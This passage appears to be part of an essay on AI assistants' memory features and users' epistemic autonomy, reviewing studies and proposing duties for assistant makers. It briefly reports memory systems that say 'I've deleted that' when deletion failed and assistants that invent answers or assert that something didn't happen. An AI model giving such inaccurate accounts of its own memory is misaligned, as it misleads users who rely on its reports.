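In the experiment closest to source monitoring, people answered 50 questions from memory, with Google or with Wikipedia. They then saw those questions again with 20 new ones and had to identify which they had answered from their own knowledge and which with the internet. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users and more often credited themselves with answers they had found online. Ward argues that finding an answer on Google can feel like just knowing it, while the text around an answer in a Wikipedia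 article reminds people that it came from somewhere else. A chatbot's short, direct reply is more like the Google result, though having to type a question to a chatbot might also remind people where the answer came from.

Later attempts to reproduce this inflated confidence had mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated it in four experiments that compared people who searched for explanations with people who only read them. Seeing a list of search results before reading was enough to produce the effect, perhaps because the preview made the explanation feel familiar. But Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge. Flanagin and Lew (2023)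 found only qualified support for the idea that people rate themselves higher when information is easy to process.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil also never checked whether their participants could give the explanations. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, had 166 people write explanations and then graded the answers. On a seven-point scale, people overrated their answers by 0.55 points when they had used the internet and by 0.25 when they had not. The difference is small and was significant only in a one-tailed test. It also concerns answers people wrote with the internet's help, not what they knew without it. People judged themselves more accurately after seeing the grading criteria, so some of the overconfidence probably came from not knowing what a good answer required.

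### Does AI have the same effect?

There is some evidence that people are overconfident when they use AI, but this doesn't always involve confusion about sources. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 people, on reasoning problems like those in the US law school admission test. In the first, a language model improved scores by about three points, but its users rated themselves about four points too high. They may have trusted the model's answers too much, without believing they had worked them out themselves. Similarly, in the witness-statement study by Zhou and colleagues, people who felt clear about an event tended to trust GPT-4's account of it.

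*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) offers some evidence that people do give an AI at least part of the credit, because participants became more confident in the AI after seeing its advice. But people who credit an AI correctly at the time can still forget its contribution a week later.

AI may also make people less likely to say "I don't remember," which is often the right answer. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

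How people use the AI seems to matter. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026) reports a University of Maryland experiment in which people read passages about the natural and social sciences and judged how well they understood them. They then reread the passages, reviewed a ChatGPT study guide, or reviewed an interactive version with blanks to fill in. Neither guide improved overall test scores more than rereading did, although people enjoyed the guides more. The interactive guide reduced overconfidence, and people who used it did better on questions that matched the blanks.

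Filling in a blank makes someone try to remember before seeing the answer. Two of Ward's experiments suggest why this helps. People who wrote down their own answers before searching were less confident in their knowledge than those who went straight to Google. People who used a version of Google that took 25 seconds to show results were no more confident than people who didn't use Google, presumably because the delay gave them time to notice that they didn't know. An assistant that answers immediately gives users little chance to notice what they don't know.

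### How one error can look like several witnesses

Suppose an assistant's summary wrongly lists an agreement to launch in May. Two weeks after reading it, the user remembers the agreement but has forgotten the summary, and asks the assistant, "Didn't we agree on May?" The assistant checks its summary and says yes. The user now seems to have two independent sources, their own memory and the assistant, but both are based on the same mistaken summary.

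Probability theory shows how much false confidence this can create. To update on a piece of evidence, multiply the odds of a claim by how much more often that evidence appears when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the user starts with even odds that the team agreed on May. The assistant records an agreement 90% of the time when there was one and 10% of the time when there wasn't, so its summary multiplies the odds by nine. The user thinks their own memory is right 80% of the time, so it multiplies the odds by four:

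| Evidence the user counts as independent | Odds of an agreement | Apparent chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| The assistant's confirmation and the user's memory | 36 to 1 | 2.7% |
| The summary, the user's memory and the assistant's confirmation | 324 to 1 | 0.3% |

If the memory came entirely from the summary, the real chance of error is still 10% in every row. The numbers are invented and few people calculate like this, but anyone who counts the same evidence twice will be too confident. The earlier estimate of how many errors remain is too optimistic for such memories, because it assumed that what users remember is independent of the record.

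The assistant's error can also return to it through the user. If the user says they remember agreeing on May, the memory system may save this as the user's own statement. The assistant then has two entries in favour of May, both of which began with its error. The user can't rely on the language model to track who mentioned May first, either. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models could distinguish words they had generated from words they had received. The models were almost perfect at identifying their own words when the task demanded little memory, but after a delay they were slightly better at identifying the words they had received.

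The user can also influence other people's memories. If the user tells Nadia that the team agreed on May, she may come to remember it that way and later confirm it. A better check would be to ask her what the team decided about the launch, without mentioning May.

Users can also make the opposite mistake and throw away good evidence. In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when the chatbot had written the sentence. Suppose a user heard Owen promise to get a quote and told the assistant, which added the promise to its summary in its own words. If Owen later denies it, the user may forget that they heard the promise themselves, assume the assistant made it up, and delete the entry.

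## What do the makers of assistants owe to users' epistemic autonomy?

A user might delete the entry about Owen's promise because they think the assistant made it up. They would probably keep it if the entry named its source. Whether an assistant's maker owes users that information, or is just offering a useful feature, depends partly on what people lose when they can't tell where their beliefs come from. Philosophers discuss this in terms of epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own beliefs, including whom and what they rely on. They disagree about what autonomy requires, and their accounts sometimes favour different designs.

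### Three accounts of epistemic autonomy

The most demanding account of epistemic autonomy equates it with self-reliance. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a book on epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker's description of someone who "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what they have found out for themselves. Such a person would not ask Nadia, let alone an assistant, what the team decided.

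Fricker does not recommend living this way, and thinks anyone who tried would be paranoid or deeply irrational. John Hardwig similarly argued in 1985 that people who insisted on it would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because nobody has time to check everything. A more modest version requires self-reliance only on certain subjects. Many philosophers see nothing wrong with taking an archaeologist's word for the age of an artifact, but are uneasy about adopting a moral view on someone's say-so. A person's own past might be another such subject, since someone who was present has evidence that others lack.

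Self-governance is less demanding, because it allows people to rely on others if they do it well. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgement, but must have independent reasons to think it is likely to be correct and must weigh it against contrary evidence. The user can therefore accept an assistant's report of Owen's promise without remembering the promise, as long as they have some reason to think the assistant gets such things right and stay open to signs that it hasn't.

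Tanesini, in *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, explains autonomy in terms of answerability. People are answerable for a belief if they can weigh the reasons for and against it. Someone who takes a friend's word is still answerable if they could consider reasons not to trust the friend. Someone indoctrinated by a guru is not, however many arguments they recite, because they can no longer consider that the guru might be wrong. People can also be answerable for bad beliefs and decisions. Tanesini's example is a person who goes sailing without checking the forecast.

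For Tanesini, answerability matters because it makes people fit to inform others. When the user tells Nadia that the team agreed on May, Nadia can judge how far to trust the claim if the user can add "I read it in the summary". If the user has forgotten the summary, Nadia will probably take the claim for an eyewitness report.

People don't choose what they remember, however. Matheson and Lougheed mention Finnur Dellsén's proposal that autonomy is better understood as governing what one accepts, or treats as true, rather than what one believes. A user who seems to remember an agreement can still decide not to book the venue until someone confirms it, but they can't decide to stop remembering it. Telling users to be careful may therefore protect their decisions better than their memories.

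Under the third account, non-interference, autonomy includes freedom from tampering with one's mind. This account covers an assistant's records only if memory can extend beyond the head. If memory can, altering a user's stored notes may be more like altering their memory than like giving them bad information.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the best-known argument that memory can extend beyond the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, where he writes down what he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and also goes to 53rd Street.

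Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides what he does as Inga's memory guides her. They imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to him but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. On their view, the twins have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

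Four features make Otto's case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether belief requires the fourth feature, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had tampered with, but do not answer.

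Wilson and colleagues expect AI to meet all four conditions more and more often. An assistant on a phone is nearly always available, and asking it a question is easier than searching a notebook. The third condition is harder to meet, because many people check what AI tells them, as Meske and colleagues' interviewees did. Oddly, this means that an assistant counts less as part of a user's mind when the user governs their reliance on it more carefully.

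The fourth condition is even harder to meet. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about its users and found that only 4% came from an explicit request to remember or change something. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, and some users may have approved entries afterwards. Even so, ChatGPT saved most of these entries without being asked, whereas Otto wrote every line of his notebook himself.

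Most of the entries reflected what users had said. An AI judge used by Dash and colleagues rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, someone asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Some entries rated as unsupported may have come from uploaded files that the judge couldn't see. If the ratings are right, the 65 people with saved entries had, on average, about three that were weakly supported or unsupported.

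Feng and Liu (2025) argue in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era* that personalised AI changes external memory from something people record to something the AI constructs about their beliefs and desires. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a user's approval of earlier AI outputs could count as past endorsement. But trusting an author is different from endorsing a particular sentence. If the fourth condition, past endorsement, doesn't matter at all, a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT could believe that they like Nirvana without ever having considered it. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to keep some form of the condition for the AI's inferences.

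Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, use a different test. They think a device becomes part of someone's mind only when the two continuously affect each other. A shopping list fails because information flows only one way, but a laptop can pass. By this test, a saved note about Owen would not be part of the user's memory, but a long conversation in which the user and the assistant piece the meeting together might be part of the user's thinking. They conclude that deliberately damaging such a device could amount to personal assault. Their argument covers only intentional harm, so it wouldn't apply to a software update that accidentally overwrote notes.

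An assistant might also be more like a person than a notebook. Clark and Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner could play the notebook's role for the other. The philosopher Telakivi argues that conversational AI needs its own category and calls such systems "quasi-social partners" in remembering. Wilson and colleagues add that when AI does the remembering and the person does nothing, the process becomes less like extended memory and more like offloading that could harm the person.

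An assistant works like Otto's notebook when it keeps a note that the user dictated or approved, and its maker should keep that note intact. The same assistant is more like a partner with an opinion when it infers something about the user. That opinion may be right even when the user is wrong, but the assistant shouldn't present it as something the user said.

### The case against special duties

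A sceptic could say that none of this creates new duties. People have always depended on testimony. Nadia doesn't log how her memory of the meeting has changed or tell her colleagues which parts she is inferring, and nobody thinks she violates their autonomy. If a user can trust Nadia and remain self-governing, the same should be true when they trust an assistant with a better record.

The sceptic can add that adults are entitled to convenience. Making someone try to remember before showing them an answer treats them like a student. For people with impaired memory, the demand would be worse than annoying, because an assistant that simply answers may let them keep appointments and run their own lives. Otto has more autonomy with his notebook than without it, so a company that added checks and warnings to protect his autonomy might reduce it.

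As the point about testimony shows, dependence alone is no reason to object. But the user can ask Nadia how she knows, and has seen over the years what she tends to get wrong. A maker can hide the equivalent information about its assistant or never record it. Linden and colleagues also note that a machine may hold the main or only record of an event, so there may be no one else to ask.

Companies also encourage this dependence. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports that memory is on by default in most of the commercial assistants it covers, which include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

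*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) compares AI companions to an investment firm whose advisers follow its playbook. The firm designed the system that makes clients rely on it, knows that they will, and profits when they do, so it shouldn't encourage that reliance while withholding the protections that reliance requires. The paper is about companions, but it lists persistent memory among the features that produce reliance. Its argument applies to a meeting assistant to the extent that the maker invites people to stop keeping their own notes.

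Some duties that makers might owe users are paternalistic, and others are not. Matheson and Lougheed describe epistemic paternalism as controlling what evidence someone gets, and possibly withholding some of it, because this makes them more likely to reach the truth. A judge does this by keeping prejudicial evidence from a jury. Showing a user where a claim came from does the opposite, since it gives them more evidence. Withholding a meeting summary until the user has tried to remember the meeting is paternalistic, even if the delay lasts only a minute, and needs a stronger justification than showing sources does. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) proposes friction in proportion to the risk of being wrong, which would rule out testing the user's memory before every answer.

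The objection about impaired memory is the strongest, and it should change what makers do. Otto gains nothing from trying to recall an address he can't remember. He also can't notice when his notebook is wrong, so he needs an accurate and stable record more than Inga does. For people like him, makers have a stronger duty to protect the record and little, if any, duty to make them practise remembering.

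### Showing where a claim came from

Suppose the user asks who is getting the printer's quote, and the assistant answers, "Owen. You told me this after the meeting on 3 March." The second sentence gives the user a reason to trust the first, which self-governance requires. It would also make the user less likely to delete the record of Owen's promise because they think the assistant made it up, or to treat the assistant's summary and their own memory of that summary as two independent sources.

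The evidence that a few words about the source in the answer itself help users remember it is indirect. Ward's Wikipedia users kept better track of what they had looked up than Google users did. Metzger and colleagues' participants, who learned about the sources only at the start, hardly remembered them, and links didn't help in Melumad and Yun's experiments. These results favour words in the answer over a link or a general notice, but researchers still need to test whether users remember the source weeks later.

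A page listing everything the assistant has stored is no substitute, because the assistant may not use what is on it. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports that on LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, 54% of the memories needed to answer questions never reached the model. A user could see the note about Owen on the page and still get an answer that didn't use it.

Naming sources makes answers longer, and the maker has to keep a link from each entry to the original conversation or recording, though some users would rather delete the recording. The software should also take the source from its own log of what it retrieved, because a language model that writes the source from scratch may invent the source too.

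### Keeping records apart from inferences

An assistant could label "Nadia suggested May" as something the user said and "The team favours May" as its own inference. Non-interference supports labelling them this way if past endorsement matters, because the user has endorsed only the first statement. Self-governance supports it whether or not the mind extends into software, because people need different reasons to trust a quotation than to trust a guess.

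Some users object to guesses about themselves. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one inferred from a user's frequent disclosures that the user wanted to be listened to rather than guided. The user disagreed: "I do not need him to be a listener."

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence that separation helps. Their system rarely stated abandoned plans as facts once it waited for confirmation. Waiting for confirmation might also keep Nadia's suggestion from being treated as a decision.

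Confirmation takes users' time, but perhaps not much. About 23% of the entries in Dash and colleagues' data were inferences or had weak or no support. Asking about each of those would have meant just under one question for every two conversations in which ChatGPT saved something. The real number depends on how well the assistant recognises its own inferences. What counts as an inference is also not always clear. When someone asked about a remark by Schopenhauer, ChatGPT saved that they were exploring his ideas, and Dash and colleagues' judge counted this as an inference.

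The assistant should also keep its questions open and not mention May, just as the user should when checking with Nadia.

### Logging changes

If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, someone who secretly changes "53rd" to "51st" has changed what he believes. The clearest requirement of non-interference is that an assistant should not rewrite a note the user approved without leaving a trace of the change. Self-governance supports the same duty, because people who think a record has stayed the same since they last read it will trust it too much if it hasn't.

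Memory systems sometimes overwrite a correct entry by mistake, and a log of changes would let the user restore it. The log could also show users where to look, and in the Waterloo experiments, a notice about one specific past change made people better at rejecting the next one. Nobody has shown that users would read a long list of routine updates. An assistant could keep the full log in the background and alert the user only when a change affects a decision, a name or a date.

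Keeping a permanent log can conflict with letting users delete what an assistant remembers. The Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from a two-day meeting at Stanford, proposes a log that programs can add to but not erase. If that log kept the text of every entry, a note about a user's health would stay in it even after the user deleted it. The log could instead record only that an entry was deleted and when, but the user could no longer undo the deletion.

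### Correcting and deleting

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who described its memory as detailed, accurate, unemotional and unforgetting. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them, and they wanted memory that was easier to see, reach and control. Twenty interviews can't show how common these views are. But the belief that ChatGPT doesn't forget is worrying, because memory systems failed to save a lot of information in the *HaluMem* tests, and people who hold this belief have little reason to keep their own copy.

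*What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research in which memory lowered users' assessments of a chatbot when they couldn't see what was stored and improved them when they could. The better assessments don't show that the memory was more accurate or that users found its errors.

Both self-governance and non-interference support a right to correct and delete. Someone who knows that an entry is wrong but can't change it has lost control of a source they depend on. Current memory systems often fail to carry out such requests. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026), in *HEAMS*, tested five designs by having a user ask for changes in ordinary conversation. They also scored how completely and accurately an assistant could describe what its memory held:

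| Memory system | Score for describing its contents | Deletions that worked | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent history kept in the prompt | 84.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Mem0 | 80.7% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Letta | 65.9% | 19.0% | 3.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.6% | 0% | 3.7% |
| MilaMem | 82.6% | 47.0% | 3.1% |

These rates don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude, whose users can also delete things through menus. Mem0 lets developers delete individual records, but the researchers' set-up didn't use that function. The test of edits was also strict, because an assistant had to update other facts that depended on the changed one and failed if it mentioned both the old and the new version. An assistant that explained what had changed could lose credit. Still, the results are bad enough that a reply such as "I've deleted that" shouldn't reassure anyone until they have checked.

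Corrections also don't always last. One person in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) said that an AI companion understood a correction at once but "later it would forget again." The paper recommends that deleting information also remove it from summaries and search indexes, where it might otherwise remain.

EU law already covers part of this duty. Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed. The right belongs to the person the data describes, so Owen could invoke it too. If he disputed the promise, someone would have to decide whether the entry was inaccurate. The right also doesn't help users identify which entries are wrong. *What should AI forget?* similarly complains that user control in general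 leaves users to find and repair mistakes one at a time.

Some users would prefer that the assistant never save certain things. Goel and colleagues instructed MilaMem not to keep certain kinds of information, such as health information. Without enforcement, it later recalled up to 100% of the forbidden facts. When a language model screened each entry, it recalled at most 15.6% of them, but its recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84.5%. A user who sets such a rule will probably lose some notes they wanted.

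### Taking a memory elsewhere

Someone who has relied on an assistant for years may find it hard to leave if they can't take their notes with them. On the self-governance account, this makes them less free to choose their source. If the notes are part of their memory, the company also controls whether they keep that part.

The Global Memory Workshop, which the Gates Foundation, Mozilla, Amazon Web Services and Stanford organised, proposes a memory that belongs to the user and works with many assistants. Each entry would carry its source, date and level of confidence, with the user's own statements kept separate from a model's inferences. An app would request the information it needed, and a control layer would check the user's permissions and pass on only the relevant entries. In one example, a student switches to another maths program and lets it see only her maths progress and learning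 preferences.

This is an untested design, and the report acknowledges that companies with the most information about users benefit from not sharing it. It also warns that errors could spread between services. Its own sample vaccination record, marked "confirmed", lists a flu shot in October 2026, although the record was last updated in February of that year. The date is presumably a typo, but every clinic that imported the record would import the error too.

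Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a limited right to portability. When a company processes personal data automatically, on the basis of consent or a contract, people can obtain the data they provided in a machine-readable format and take it to another company. Guidance that EU regulators adopted in 2017 counts data that a company observes, such as an activity log, as data people provided, but excludes what the company infers. The user's remark about Nirvana would therefore be portable, but "User likes Nirvana" might not be. The right of access in Article 15 is broader. Participants in Dash and colleagues' study used it to obtain their ChatGPT conversations, which included a record of each memory update.

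Leaving inferences out of an export may matter little, since the new assistant can make its own. But it might extract different facts from the same conversations and miss some that the old one had saved. The workshop therefore wants exports that preserve meaning rather than raw logs. Exporting both would be safer for a user's memory, because the user could check the new assistant's version against the original words. Meeting notes raise a further problem because they contain information about Owen and Nadia, and under Article 20, portability must not harm other people's rights.

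### Saying when nothing is stored

When the assistant has no entry about the printer, saying so may be the most useful thing it can do, because the user can then ask Owen. An invented answer takes away that choice. The duty to admit when there is no entry is therefore central to self-governance, and it is hard to see how any account could oppose it.

An assistant should say "I have no record of that" rather than "That didn't happen." The diary companion Luke made the second kind of mistake about Brittany. The difference matters because a missing entry is weak evidence. Suppose the user thinks there is an even chance that Owen promised to get a quote, and the assistant saves 43% of such facts, as Mem0 did in the easier *HaluMem* conversations. Suppose also that it always finds what it has saved and never invents anything. If it reports no record, the chance that Owen made the promise falls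 only to 36%:

0.57 / (0.57 + 1) = 0.36

If an assistant saved only 3% of the facts, as Mem0 did with the padded conversations, the chance would stay close to 50%. An assistant that often fails to find what it has saved should claim even less, and say that its search found nothing.

Goel and colleagues scored how well assistants described the contents of their memory, including whether they correctly reported that it was empty. The scores combine this with other criteria, so they don't show how often assistants correctly reported an empty memory. The drawbacks of the duty are mostly commercial, since users may be disappointed by an assistant that keeps admitting gaps, and a company may prefer one that always has an answer.

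### Asking before showing

The last candidate duty is to ask users what they remember before showing them the record. Self-reliance supports this duty more than the others, because asking first keeps people using their own evidence. *Althea* (2026) describes a related view from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, that a system that gives someone a correct conclusion replaces their judgement instead of supporting it. Self-governance supports asking only when the user's memory could be used to check the record.

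Early recall and open questions helped people in several of the memory experiments, though not reliably against false suggestions. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which AI guided people through tasks such as using a new coffee machine. People who received prompts remembered the process better than those who only followed instructions. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) cites evidence that deliberate friction, such as prompts to reflect, makes people less likely to accept bad AI suggestions. Neither finding is about checking an old record, so the case for this duty is promising but incomplete.

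Users are also most likely to resent this duty. In another study that Wilson and colleagues cite, people preferred a memory assistant that needed no queries to one they had to operate. Makers have a reason to have the assistant ask users what they remember before giving an answer when the user attended the event, the matter is important and no recording exists. The reason is stronger soon after a meeting, when the user still remembers details that the summary may have missed. Makers should let people skip the question or turn it off permanently, and the assistant should answer simple requests, such as one for the printer's phone number, straight away.
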